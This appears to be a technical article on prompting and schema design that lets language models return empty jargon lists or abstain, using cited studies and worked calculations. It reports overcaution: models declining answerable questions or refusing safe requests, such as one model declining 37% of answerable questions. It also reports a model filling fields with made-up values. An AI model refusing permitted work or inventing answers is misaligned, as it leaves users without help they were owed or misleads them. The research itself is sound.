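A developer could give a jargon finder a schema with one required field, "terms", that holds a list of text entries. If the schema sets no minimum length for the list, the right output for a specialist who knows every term is an empty list. If the minimum is one, an empty list is invalid, and the best valid output is a placeholder.

Barali and Paudel found that 7.7% of 9,542 public schemas require a list of text entries or records to contain at least one item, and the minimum was nearly always exactly one. Their results on documents with nothing to list are the best available guide to the effect of such a minimum.

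| Schema | Lists with at least one item |
|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.9% |
| Minimum of one, not enforced | 42.3% |
| Minimum of one, enforced | 82.4% |

Suppose a specialist reads 100 abstracts and knows every term in 20 of them. At these rates, the schema with an enforced minimum would list unneeded terms for about 16 of those 20 abstracts, and the schema without a minimum would do so for about 7. Allowing an empty list would therefore prevent more than half of these errors, but many would remain. Error rates for jargon could be higher, because the abstract doesn't show what the reader knows.

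Requiring at least one item has little benefit. It can prevent a missed term only when the model would otherwise have wrongly returned an empty list. For the student in the earlier example, who needs three terms explained, it doesn't ensure that the model finds more than one. Developers should also check the schema for other required fields, because a field such as "hardest term" would force the model to name a term even if the main list could be empty.

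## Prompts that permit an empty or declined answer

Removing the minimum from a schema lets a model return an empty list, but Barali and Paudel's models still listed something for about a third of the documents that had nothing to list. Developers can try to reduce that share through the prompt, using anything from one extra sentence to dozens of extra model calls. Nobody seems to have compared these techniques for identifying jargon for a particular reader, so the evidence comes from factual questions, safety tests and other kinds of extraction. The sample prompts below assume that the model also receives the abstract and a short description of the reader.

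### A sentence that permits an empty list

The cheapest technique is a request that doesn't presuppose any jargon, followed by permission to return nothing:

> List any terms in this abstract that this reader would not know. If there are none, return an empty list.

This tells the model that an empty list is valid and how to format it. Wang (2026), in *Using an LLM to Tackle Difficult Cases in NER for Nepali Tweets*, gave Gemma 4 26B similar permission when asking it to find the people, places, organisations, dates and events named in tweets. Formatting errors were rare, and all but one were a list with an empty list inside it. Wang corrected these automatically, but a program that counted entries would have recorded one name where the model had found none.

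If the schema also has a field for a single value, such as "hardest term", the prompt should specify a value to return when nothing applies. Vercel's developer help page *Object generation failed with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI's structured outputs accept fields that can be null but not optional ones.

A model can still make up an answer when the prompt permits an empty one. In *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes telling GPT-5.2 to leave every field at its default value if it couldn't extract meaningful data. When the input was empty, the model filled the fields with made-up values. The developer couldn't reproduce this by calling the model directly, so the fault may lie in OpenAI's testing page. Most of Usman's open models also rarely used the no-answer option.

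An empty list can't express doubt about the reader. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* advises developers to give Claude explicit permission to say "I don't know", and a jargon prompt could offer both answers:

> If this reader would know every term, return an empty list. If the description says too little to judge, return null.

Most of the research concerns "I don't know".

### What an "I don't know" instruction costs

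*The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain* (El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues, 2024) tested eight small open models on 8,920 questions about laws and court cases, such as who wrote the majority opinion in a case. Half of the prompts included an instruction to respond "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Some prompts also included five worked examples, none with the answer "I don't know". The table shows the results per 100 questions for SaulLM, a model with extra training on legal texts.

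| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, no instruction | 62.9 | 37.1 | 0.0 |
| Examples and instruction | 48.9 | 11.3 | 39.8 |
| No examples, no instruction | 60.9 | 39.0 | 0.1 |
| No examples, instruction | 9.9 | 4.5 | 85.6 |

When the prompt included examples, the instruction raised SaulLM's precision from 63% to 81% and lowered its recall from 63% to 49%. Per 100 questions, SaulLM gave 14 fewer right answers and about 26 fewer wrong ones, so it mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

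Without examples, the instruction raised SaulLM's precision only to 68% and cut its recall from 61% to 10%. Per 100 questions, the model lost 51 right answers and avoided fewer than 35 wrong ones. About 60% of the questions it declined were therefore ones it would otherwise have answered correctly, almost exactly the share expected from declining at random.

The same sentence had little effect on other models. Without examples, Llama 3 8B declined 4.8% of the questions and Phi-3 only 2.1%. A developer who switches models therefore can't assume that an instruction will have the same effect.

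### Why a stronger instruction moves the threshold

Suppose a model scores each term by how unlikely the reader is to know it, and lists every term above a threshold. An instruction to be stricter raises the threshold. This removes familiar terms that scored just above the old threshold, but also unfamiliar terms with similar scores. To remove only the familiar ones, the model needs scores that separate the two groups better, but a warning about mistakes contains no information about the reader or the terms.

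Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, measures these two things separately. Let H be the share of cases where the model should decline and does, and F the share where it should answer but declines. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). A higher d′ means that the model separates the two kinds of case better. A lower c means that it declines more readily.

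The 2024 tests by Madhusudhan and colleagues show both kinds of change. Their standard prompt included "I Don't Know/None of the above" as an option. A second version added a warning that wrong answers could have extreme consequences and an instruction to choose that option at "the slightest suspicion" of not knowing the answer, or if the right answer was missing. The table gives d′ and c, calculated from the published rates. MMLU contains exam questions, and Pop-QA contains simple factual questions about people and works.

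| Model and test | Prompt | Unanswerable declined | Answerable declined | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | Standard | 18.6% | 9.2% | 0.44 | 1.11 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | Warning | 71.4% | 57.0% | 0.39 | −0.37 |
| Mistral 7B, Pop-QA | Standard | 51.2% | 9.0% | 1.37 | 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B, Pop-QA | Warning | 96.6% | 49.6% | 1.84 | −0.91 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Pop-QA | Standard | 83.6% | 8.2% | 2.37 | 0.21 |
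| GPT-4 Turbo, Pop-QA | Warning | 97.8% | 13.0% | 3.14 | −0.44 |

On MMLU, the warning almost quadrupled the share of unanswerable questions that Mistral declined, but the model also declined six times as many answerable ones, and its ability to tell the two apart didn't improve. On Pop-QA, the warning did help models tell them apart, especially GPT-4 Turbo, though Mistral's accuracy on answerable questions still fell from 84% to 49%. The warning may have helped on Pop-QA because it also explained when to use the option, which the standard prompt didn't.

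A more dramatic warning doesn't always make a model decline more often. When Madhusudhan and colleagues told the models that the user would be imprisoned and fined for mistakes, Mistral declined fewer than half of the Pop-QA questions, compared with 73% under the milder warning. They suggest that smaller models had trouble following the longer instruction.

More recent evidence comes from safety refusals, which are only an analogy for empty answers. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under instructions of increasing clarity. The vaguest instructions named a priority, such as safety, while the clearest stated conditions and a default for uncertain cases. Average c, the bias against refusing, fell from 0.506 to 0.363, while d′, the ability to distinguish unsafe requests from safe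 ones, changed little, from 2.36 to 2.41. A model with those averages would go from refusing 75% of unsafe requests to 80%, and from 4.6% of safe ones to 5.8%. Differences in d′ were much larger between models than between prompts.

Changing the model can therefore improve decisions about when to hold back in a way that a stricter prompt can't. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents hold back from tasks they shouldn't carry out. GPT-5.5 was better than GPT-5.4 at telling these tasks from ones it should carry out, with a d′ of 1.78 compared with 1.37. Those figures imply that GPT-5.5 held back on slightly fewer of the tasks it shouldn't carry out (66% compared with 71%), but on far fewer of the tasks it should (9% compared with 21%).

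### A stated criterion for inclusion

A prompt has a better chance of improving the separation if it tells the model something about the task. One option is to define what counts:

> Mark a term only if this reader could not explain it and would lose the point of the sentence without it. Do not mark a term just because it is technical.

This should help when the model applies a different rule from the reader's. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) attributes some over-marking to a "miscellaneous" category whose boundaries are too vague. "Jargon" is similarly vague, since a term can be technical, unfamiliar or an obstacle to understanding without being all three.

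Definitions don't always help. When Wang added definitions of the five entity types to a prompt without examples, F1 on the most difficult tweets rose only from 57.9 to 58.2. When the prompt included examples, definitions sometimes lowered the score. Gemma 4 had presumably already learned what a person or a place was. A definition of jargon might help more, but the model would still have to guess whether the reader could explain the term.

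### Examples whose right answer is empty

Worked examples can show the model that an empty list is a normal answer. For jargon, it makes sense to use the same abstract twice, with different readers:

> Example 1: The abstract is about A/B testing, and the reader is a first-year history student. The correct answer is the list "A/B testing", "statistical power".
>
> Example 2: The abstract is the same, but the reader is an analyst who has run A/B tests for ten years. The correct answer is an empty list.

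The closest measurement is in *sebis at CRF Filling 2026* (Sommer, Till and Matthes, 2026), which used MedGemma-27B, Google's medical model, to fill in forms from hospital notes about emergency patients with breathing problems. The correct answer for most fields was "unknown" because the note didn't mention the item. Adding ten examples for each field raised the model's macro-F1, an average of F1 scores, from 0.330 to 0.572. Since "unknown" was by far the most common label, many of those examples must have shown it as the right answer.

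The gain can't all be credited to the empty examples, because the examples also showed the model the format and the permitted values. The score of 0.604 may also be too high, because Sommer and colleagues took both the examples and the test notes for this comparison from the same small training set. Their final system scored 0.55 on the contest's hidden test.

Wang capped empty examples at 25% of each prompt, although more than a third of the test tweets contained no names. Going from no examples to 40 similar ones raised F1 on the difficult tweets by almost ten points, but Wang didn't vary the share of empty ones. *LC-ICL* (2026) reports gains from adding examples of wrong answers labelled with the cause of the error. A jargon prompt could show "SystemVerilog" as a wrong answer for a hardware engineer and explain that the engineer uses the language every day.

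Too many empty examples could teach a model to return nothing by default. If the developer knows how often a reader needs no explanations for an abstract, a sensible starting point is to leave the same share of examples empty.

### A yes-or-no question before any listing

Another technique separates the decision to list from the listing itself:

> Does this abstract contain any term that this reader would not know? Answer yes or no.

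The system first asks whether there is anything to list, and requests the list only if the answer is yes. The model therefore decides before starting a list, when it might add items just to fill it, and "no" fits the requested format. *MUSE* (2026), a system that extracts problems and solutions from scientific papers, similarly filters out unsuitable paragraphs before extraction.

Sommer and colleagues measured the effect by first asking whether the note contained information about each field. They call the figures below rates, but each row adds up to 100%, so the figures appear to be shares of outcomes, excluding correct "unknown" entries.

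| Prompt | Right value | False positive | Missed value | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no examples | 7.4% | 92.4% | 0.3% | 0.330 |
| Yes or no first, no examples | 26.2% | 66.0% | 7.9% | 0.423 |
| Direct, with examples | 40.0% | 50.5% | 9.5% | 0.572 |
| Yes or no first, with examples | 40.6% | 44.7% | 14.8% | 0.604 |

If that reading is right, the first question raised precision from 44% to 48% in the prompts with examples, and lowered recall from 81% to 73%. Even the best version produced more false positives than correct values. For jargon, a mistaken "no" would also do more harm than it did here, because one answer covers the whole abstract, so a student who needed three explanations would get none.

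Adding "unsure" as a third answer may do more harm than good. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added "Unknown" as an option to true-or-false logic questions that had definite answers. In the revised version of the study, three inexpensive models chose it 34.5% of the time. For every 100 questions, the option reduced the number of right answers by about 20 and wrong answers by about 15. A random word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect, because the models treated it as a placeholder for uncertainty. The same change made little difference on most multiple-choice questions.

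When Ling and colleagues removed the option to decline, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had declined, which the researchers took as evidence that the models could have answered them. But guessing would get 50% right, and a model that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 66%, so the models were probably unsure about many of these questions.

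### A separate judgement on each candidate

Instead of asking for a list, a developer can have a program collect the candidate terms and ask about them one at a time:

> Term: "Monte Carlo tree search". Would this reader need an explanation of this term to follow the abstract? Answer yes or no.

If the model answers a separate yes-or-no question about each possible item, it never has a list to fill, and the result is an empty list whenever every answer is "no". The drawbacks are the cost of the extra calls and more chances to make a mistake.

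*Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026) asked models for this kind of judgement on whether the verb in a phrase adds little meaning, as in "take a walk". The prompt included examples of both answers. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, correctly classified 86% of the phrases that qualified, and 92% and 76% of the phrases in two sets that didn't. Llama 3.1 8B correctly classified 88% of the qualifying phrases but only 51% and 61% of the others, so a model can still mark too many phrases when asked to judge each one separately.

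Even 92% accuracy on each term is too low for a long list of candidates. A specialist who knows all ten terms would correctly get an empty list only a little over 40% of the time, and about 6% of the time at 76% accuracy.

### A second pass that removes items

A model can also draft a list and then review it:

> For each term on this list, decide whether this reader already knows it. Remove the terms they know. The final list may be empty.

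A second pass can remove wrong items but can't recover missed ones. Wang had Gemma 4 check each name it had extracted, then deleted the names it rejected. Recall fell from 71.7% to 70.2%, while precision rose by a little over one point, so F1 barely changed.

This is unsurprising if the model makes both decisions from the same knowledge. One of Qian's models likewise approved almost as many of its wrong items as its right ones. A review prompt that hints at mistakes could cause the opposite error and lead the model to remove terms the reader needs, much as Jin and Chen's models rejected correct programs when they also had to explain and fix faults.

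### A confidence threshold from repeated samples

Repeated sampling uses the ordinary listing prompt several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words. The program then applies a rule:

> Run the listing prompt five times. Keep a term only if it appears in at least four of the five lists. If no term does, return an empty list.

If the runs are independent, a term the model lists 90% of the time has about a 92% chance of surviving, compared with 19% for a term it lists half the time and 3% for one it lists 30% of the time. The rule therefore removes terms the model lists inconsistently. It does not remove errors the model makes consistently, such as listing "SystemVerilog" for every reader because it looks technical. Requiring all five lists to agree would raise the threshold for every term, as a stronger instruction does.

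Asking the model to state its confidence is easier but less reliable. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence, then later asked whether they would commit to each answer or withdraw it. In four models that answered without reasoning first, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers did better, at 0.62 to 0.80. Stated confidence predicted whether the model would commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct.

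When a prompt states a threshold, the confidence that the model reports already reflects that instruction, according to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). A developer who wants a confidence rating for each term should therefore ask for the ratings without mentioning a threshold, then apply the threshold in the program.

### An instruction, an external gate and both together

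Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared an instruction to abstain with a gate, a program that blocks answers with too little support. The gate uses three scores between 0 and 1:

- A, how far three sampled answers agree
- P, how similar the answer stays when the question is rephrased
- C, the share of words in the answer that also appear in the supplied text.

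It then calculates S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3 and blocks the answer if S is above 0.55. The table shows how often each model answered when it should have abstained, as a share of 50 questions, 10 of which were answerable.

| Model | Neither | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

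The gate failed mainly when two sources contradicted each other. The models picked one source and consistently repeated its answer in words from the text. Even the lowest scores on these missed cases, about 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, give S = 0.54, just below the limit. With the instruction, both GPT-4o models declined all of these cases, but each also declined one of the ten answerable questions, while the gate alone blocked none of the ten.

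Hintsanen concludes that neither method was sufficient alone. The results don't support this for the two GPT-4o models, because the combination performed the same as the instruction alone, including the one needless abstention. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the gate improved the result by one question.

A second test gives stronger support for using the gate with weak models. When 100 questions came with no supporting text, the instruction alone made GPT-3.5 Turbo abstain on 62, while the gate blocked all 100 answers. But C is always zero without a text, so an answer could pass only if A and P added up to at least 1.35. A simpler program could have checked whether the text field was empty. The test also couldn't detect false abstention, because abstaining was always correct.

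The gate would need changes to handle jargon. Terms copied from an abstract always appear in it, so C would be close to 1 whether or not the reader knew the terms.

### Models that decline answerable questions

In *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of error with nearly the same questions. They wrote 54 questions answerable from documents about invented companies and people. They removed the supporting documents to create 54 unanswerable versions, and added six questions with contradictory or incomplete evidence. In every prompt, they instructed the model to say so if it lacked the evidence to answer. The table shows some of the English results.

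| Model | Unanswerable, handled correctly | Answerable, wrongly declined |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 87% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 22% |

Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the unanswerable questions, handling 58 of the 60 correctly, two more than GPT-5. But it also declined 20 of the 54 answerable questions, while GPT-5 declined only 5. Llama 3.1 8B declined more answerable questions than GPT-5 and also handled fewer of the unanswerable ones correctly.

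All four models date from 2025 or earlier. Each question counts for almost two percentage points. Itai and colleagues used the same instruction throughout, so their test can't show how many of the false abstentions the instruction caused. Results also varied by language, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined only 15% of the answerable questions in Japanese.

### How to test a jargon prompt

A test of a jargon prompt should include both readers who know every term in an abstract and readers who don't. Suppose a developer tries three prompts on 100 pairs of reader and abstract where the reader knows every term, and on another 100 where some terms are unfamiliar.

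| Prompt | Correct empty lists | False empty lists | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, simple permission | 40 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 1.39 |
| B, permission and a stern warning | 70 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 1.37 |
| C, permission and matched examples | 70 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 2.17 |

B and C would score the same on a test that used only the first group. The second group shows that B is just a stricter version of A, while C is better at distinguishing the two kinds of pair. These numbers are invented, and a real test might show that examples do no better than warnings.

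The developer should measure precision and recall for each term in the second group, as well as counting empty lists, because a stricter prompt can cut a student's list from three needed terms to one without emptying it.

Whether B is better than A depends on how often the right list is empty. If it is empty for 20 pairs in 100, B would return 6 more correct empty lists than A and 12 more incorrect ones. If it is empty for 80 in 100, B would return 24 more correct empty lists and 3 more incorrect ones.

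## How information about the reader changes what is selected

Adding user metadata to a prompt, such as the reader's field, job or number of publications, might help a model judge which terms that person knows. Making the prompt stricter can't do this because it adds no information about the reader. If the prompt mentions that the reader studies how computers process language, the model should become more confident that they know "distributional semantics" and leave it off the list. If the reader knows every term in an abstract, enough omissions like this should produce an empty list.

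In the main public test of this idea, GPT-4 marked almost every term when it had no information about the reader, and still marked most terms when it had some facts about them. The reader's ratings of other terms worked much better, but only when researchers used them to train a model.

### How a fact should shorten a list

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a fact should make:

new odds = old odds × (share with this fact among people who know the term) / (share with this fact among people who don't)

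Suppose half of all computer scientists know a certain linguistics term, so the odds that a reader who is a computer scientist knows it are 1 to 1. Suppose also that researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, are four times as common among those who know the term as among those who don't. Learning that the reader works in NLP then raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. The linguistics term therefore drops off the list, while a chemistry term stays on because its estimate barely changes.

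A publication count, by contrast, affects the estimates for all terms about equally, because someone with 60 papers probably knows a few more terms of every kind than someone with two. If the ratio is 1.5 for every term, a 50% chance that the reader knows a term rises to 60%. The ranking of the terms hardly changes, so the count, like a stern warning in the prompt, makes the model mark fewer terms without helping it choose which ones.

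Real readers' knowledge of terms differs by subfield, but not always by much. Of the 11 computer scientists in Guo and colleagues' study, the two who worked on theory and neural networks knew an average of 72% of the mathematics terms, compared with 44% for the others. The three NLP researchers knew 64% of the linguistics terms, and the other eight knew 57%.

### GPT-4 with and without facts about the reader

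The published version of the study by Guo and colleagues (2024) has 10,571 ratings because each reader went through all 100 abstracts. The abstracts came from 22 fields, and the researchers sampled them from papers that computer scientists often look at. An older OpenAI model had picked out up to ten important terms from each abstract. The readers had published between 1 and 60 papers.

GPT-4 judged one term at a time. Each prompt contained the term, the abstract and a slot for related data. The model had to answer 0 if the reader knew the subject well and could describe it to others, or 1 if they knew little about it or had never come across it. The researchers tried four kinds of related data:

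- nothing about the reader
- metadata, which included the reader's subfield, publication count, reference count and year of first paper, along with the field of the abstract
- abstracts of the reader's own papers
- labelled examples, which were other terms with the reader's ratings.

The test set had 2,200 ratings of 200 terms, and in 45.9% of the ratings the reader didn't know the term. Without information about the reader, GPT-4 identified unfamiliar terms with 100.0% recall and 46.1% precision. Marking every term as unfamiliar would have given 100.0% recall and 45.9% precision.

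The paper doesn't give the flagged share, but it follows from the published scores. Recall times the base rate is the number of correct marks as a share of all terms, and dividing by precision turns correct marks into total marks:

flagged share = recall × base rate / precision

With no personal data, that is 1.000 × 0.459 / 0.461, or about 99.6%. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for the other methods. The final digit is approximate, because the published scores are rounded averages.

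| Method | Recall | Precision | Flagged share (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, labelled examples | 99.6% | 45.8% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4, no personal data | 100.0% | 46.1% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4, field of the abstract only | 99.7% | 46.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-4, reader's own papers | 98.7% | 47.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4, year of first paper only | 95.9% | 47.5% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4, all metadata | 94.4% | 48.4% | 89.5% |
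| GPT-4, subfield only | 95.3% | 49.6% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4, reference count only | 79.5% | 48.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4, publication count only | 77.5% | 48.9% | 72.7% |
| Regression trained on the reader's own ratings | 55.3% | 67.2% | 37.8% |

GPT-4 was most precise when given only the reader's subfield, but it still marked nearly twice as many terms as there were terms the readers didn't know. The difference in precision between giving it only the subfield and giving it all the metadata is within the margin of error, so the other metadata may not have lowered precision.

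Several explanations from earlier sections don't apply here, because GPT-4 didn't have to fill a list or meet a quota, and "0" was a valid answer for every term.

The wording of the prompt may explain some of the extra marks. The researchers counted a rating of 3 out of 5 as familiar, but a reader who chose 3 might not know the subject well enough to describe it to others. GPT-4 could follow the prompt correctly by marking a term for such a reader, and the mark would still count as a false positive. The prompt also had no option for "not enough information", which would have been the most accurate answer when the slot for related data was empty.

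### Fewer terms, but not better ones

Adding the publication count made GPT-4 mark far fewer terms, with hardly any gain in precision. For every 100 terms, it removed about 27 marks, about 10 of them on terms the reader didn't know. Removing 27 marks at random would have been only slightly worse, losing about 12 such terms. Adding the subfield removed about 11 marks, only 2 of them on terms the reader didn't know.

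This fits the idea that a publication count shifts every estimate in the same direction. GPT-4 may have treated a long publication record as a sign of broad knowledge. That inference would be unreliable here, because the papers were in computer science and the abstracts were from other fields.

Most of these differences don't show up in F1. GPT-4 scored 63.1 with no personal data and 65.2 with the subfield, while the regression scored 60.6. In the first version of the paper, from November 2023, Guo and colleagues compared the methods by F1 alone and called prompting without personal data "a strong baseline". The published version added precision and recall, which show that this baseline was nearly the same as marking everything.

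The ranking by accuracy is very different. A program that marked nothing would have classified 54.1% of the terms correctly. Calculated from the same scores, GPT-4's accuracy was 46% with no personal data and 53% with the subfield, and the regression's was 67%. None of the GPT-4 prompts in the table beat an empty list on this measure, although an empty list would be useless to readers.

Most of the terms GPT-4 wrongly marked were familiar to the majority of readers. Guo and colleagues give "coffee production" and "food supply chains" as examples, and note that a reader could guess their meaning from context. These are important phrases in abstracts from unfamiliar fields, so the model may have treated terms from outside the reader's field as unknown to the reader.

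The readers who knew the most terms got the least precise lists. If a model marks nearly every term, its precision for each reader is about equal to the share of terms that reader doesn't know. When the prompt included the subfield, the standard deviation across the 11 readers was 17.5 percentage points for GPT-4's precision and 4.1 for its recall. Most of the spread in precision probably comes from differences between the readers, since the model treated them all similarly.

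GPT-4 also over-predicted when asked whether readers would need a definition, which is closer to what a reading tool has to predict. Readers said they wanted definitions for 28.6% of the test terms. By the same calculation, GPT-4 predicted that they would need one for about 88% of the terms when given no personal data, and for 81% when given the reader's subfield. The regression predicted about 18%. The prompt asked whether the reader "might need" a definition, which probably made GPT-4 more likely to answer yes.

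### What a reader's ratings reveal

The regression was a much simpler program than GPT-4, but it had learned from about 750 of the reader's own ratings. For each term, it used measures such as how often the term appeared in the reader's papers and how close the abstract was to those papers. Another measure, called specificity, compares how common a term is in the abstract with how common it is in a collection of papers that stands for what the reader knows:

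specificity = log(share of the abstract / share of the collection)

A term that makes up 1 in 100 words of the abstract and 1 in 100,000 words of the collection has a specificity of log(1,000), or about 6.9. A high value suggests that the reader has rarely seen the term. The researchers calculated these measures for three collections: the reader's own papers, papers from their subfield, and computer science papers in general.

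All 11 regressions relied on the abstract's field, but telling GPT-4 the field made no difference. This is probably because the regressions could combine the field with the reader's ratings. If a reader had known most of the art terms but few of the chemistry terms, a regression could predict the same pattern in new abstracts. GPT-4 had only the field's name, which it could probably have inferred from the abstract.

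The regression had the opposite weakness to GPT-4. It did well on terms that most readers knew, but its recall was 55.3%, so it left out almost half of the terms that readers didn't know, including many of the hardest ones.

Ratings from a similar person worked better than either. Guo et al. found the colleague whose ratings on the training terms agreed most with the reader's, then copied that colleague's ratings of the test terms, which gave a recall of 76.0% and a precision of 68.2%. A real system could do this only if the colleague had already rated those terms.

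Six of the readers shared a subfield with another reader, three in NLP and three in computer vision, but only one of the six matched best with someone in their own subfield. All three NLP researchers matched best with the same computer vision researcher. This helps explain why a reader's subfield is useful to a model but can't replace ratings.

### A model trained for each reader

*Explain Less, Understand More* used the same ratings to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of the 11 readers. The method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, so a developer can store one set for each reader. The trained models reached an F1 of 77.9, with 77.8% recall and 78.0% precision. These figures imply that the models flagged 45.8% of terms, almost exactly the 45.9% that the readers didn't know.

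Most of the correction in how many terms the model marked didn't require information about the reader. When the researchers trained it on the same number of ratings from the other ten people, its recall was 63.9% and its precision was 65.5%, which implies that it marked 44.8% of the terms, about the right share. Training on the reader's own ratings added 13 points of F1 by improving which terms it marked. A developer whose only problem is that lists are too long could therefore fix much of it with other people's ratings.

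Even these models would seldom return an empty list when they should. The share of familiar terms that a model wrongly marks is

flagged share × (1 − precision) / (1 − base rate)

which is about 19% for the models trained on each reader, 23% for the regression and 82% for GPT-4 with the subfield. If errors are independent, a reader who knows all ten terms in an abstract would correctly get an empty list about 13% of the time from the trained models, 7% of the time from the regression, and practically never from GPT-4. Neither study measured this directly. Guo and colleagues split the data by term, so the test set contained an average of only two terms per abstract.

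Metadata helped only when the model had neither the reader's own ratings nor many ratings from other people, raising F1 from 53.4 to 58.6. It did not help the models trained on each reader's own ratings, which scored 77.9 without it and 76.8 with it, or the model trained on a full set of other people's ratings, which scored 64.7 without it and 64.3 with it.

There, the metadata made the lists longer. The calculated share of terms flagged rose from about 36% to 41%, and most of the extra flags were correct. The share of unfamiliar terms that the model flagged rose by 7 percentage points, while the share of familiar terms it wrongly flagged rose by only about 2 points.

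A written profile of the reader raised F1 further, to 60.4, but mainly because the model marked more terms as unfamiliar, whether or not the reader knew them. The share of unfamiliar terms it found rose by 16 points, and the share of familiar terms it wrongly marked rose by about 15. A language model had written the profile from the metadata, so it contained no new facts about the reader.

### How many ratings are enough

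Few people would rate hundreds of terms before using a reading tool, so the results with fewer ratings matter more in practice. The table shows the published percentages of the training data as approximate numbers of ratings per reader.

| Training data for each reader | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 ratings | 53.5 | 56.0% | 51.5% |
| About 58 ratings | 63.6 | 59.8% | 69.0% |
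| The reader's papers, no ratings | 54.6 | 77.5% | 45.0% |
| The reader's papers and about 58 ratings | 77.0 | 78.9% | 75.4% |
| About 570 ratings | 77.9 | 77.8% | 78.0% |

Training on a reader's papers and ratings together worked far better than training on either alone. With papers alone, the model's precision was slightly below the base rate, so it chose terms no better than chance. Adding 58 ratings worked almost as well as adding all 570. At ten terms per abstract, a reader could supply 58 ratings from six abstracts. For readers with five or fewer publications, the researchers added other papers from the same subfield, so a long publication record may not be necessary.

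Labelled examples may not have helped GPT-4 because there were too few of them. Guo and colleagues put at most ten in a prompt, and the result with 6 ratings was also weak. A handful of ratings covers very little of what a person knows. GPT-4 might have done better with 58, but ratings may also be more useful for training than in a prompt.

The trained models kept some of GPT-4's tendencies. For one reader with a mixed background, training improved recall but also led the model to mark common research terms such as "meta-analyses" and "quantitative research". *Explain Less, Understand More* describes this as confusing how scholarly a term is with how hard it is for that reader.

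All these results come from the same 11 computer scientists and 100 abstracts, and the GPT-4 results date from September 2023. No one seems to have published a rerun with a leading 2026 model. Such a model might well predict correctly that most people understand "coffee production". It would still have to predict whether a particular reader had encountered a particular chemistry term, and the modest overlap between people in the same subfield limits how accurate that prediction can be.

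### Playing the part of a patient

Patients who read their own medical records also differ in which terms they need explained. Lim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model-based Role-Playing for Personalized Medical Jargon Extraction*, tested whether a model could adapt to these differences if the prompt told it to be a certain kind of person, for example "a person in the age range of 18-24". They asked 270 online workers to mark the medical terms in 20 sentences from patient records, and sorted the workers into 14 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and how often they read about health. They counted a term as correct for a group if most of its members had marked it.

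| Model and prompt | F1 without a role | F1 with a role |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, no examples | 46.06 | 47.64 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 47.76 | 48.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, four labelled sentences | 54.54 | 54.51 |
| GPT-4, four labelled sentences | 54.58 | 55.21 |

Without labelled sentences, adding the role improved F1 in 133 of 140 comparisons, but the gains were tiny. Adding four labelled sentences raised GPT-4's score by almost seven points, about ten times as much as adding the role did.

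The roles had little chance to affect the results in this test. The 14 groups disagreed about only 31 of the 709 terms, and in six of the 20 sentences they all gave the same answer. The prompt also asked for "all the medical terms present", not the terms that this person would find difficult, so a young adult and a retired nurse could give the same correct answer.

The small gain may not have come from personalisation. Asking a model to play any ordinary person might make it choose terms more like a layperson would. To separate the two effects, researchers could score the answers for one role against another group's marks. If a model playing a 20-year-old matched the over-65s' marks just as well, the particular role wouldn't matter.

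In one example from the study, the model selected too many terms. Answering as someone aged 18 to 24, it listed ten from a sentence about blood vessels in the leg, including "filling" and "technical defect". A labelled answer for the same sentence, based on the workers' marks, contained three.

Averages over groups also hide individual differences. If 40 people in a group of 74 mark a term, it counts as jargon for all 74. A model that matched the group perfectly would still be wrong about that term for the other 34.

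Specialist training can also make a model worse at judging what a non-specialist knows. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) compared the ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained further on medical text. Each model had to decide whether terms in patients' records were jargon for a layperson, and half of them were. The ordinary model was right 58.8% of the time and the medical one 53.1%. The medical model got 368 terms wrong that the ordinary model got right, and 367 of these were non-jargon terms that it had marked as jargon.

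Both scores are low, but the labels are also questionable. Experts had marked all the terms as hard for people with at most a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun counted a term as ordinary if its medical definition was close to a non-medical one in Wiktionary, but some of those terms could still be hard for patients with that level of education.

### Search histories and other detailed records

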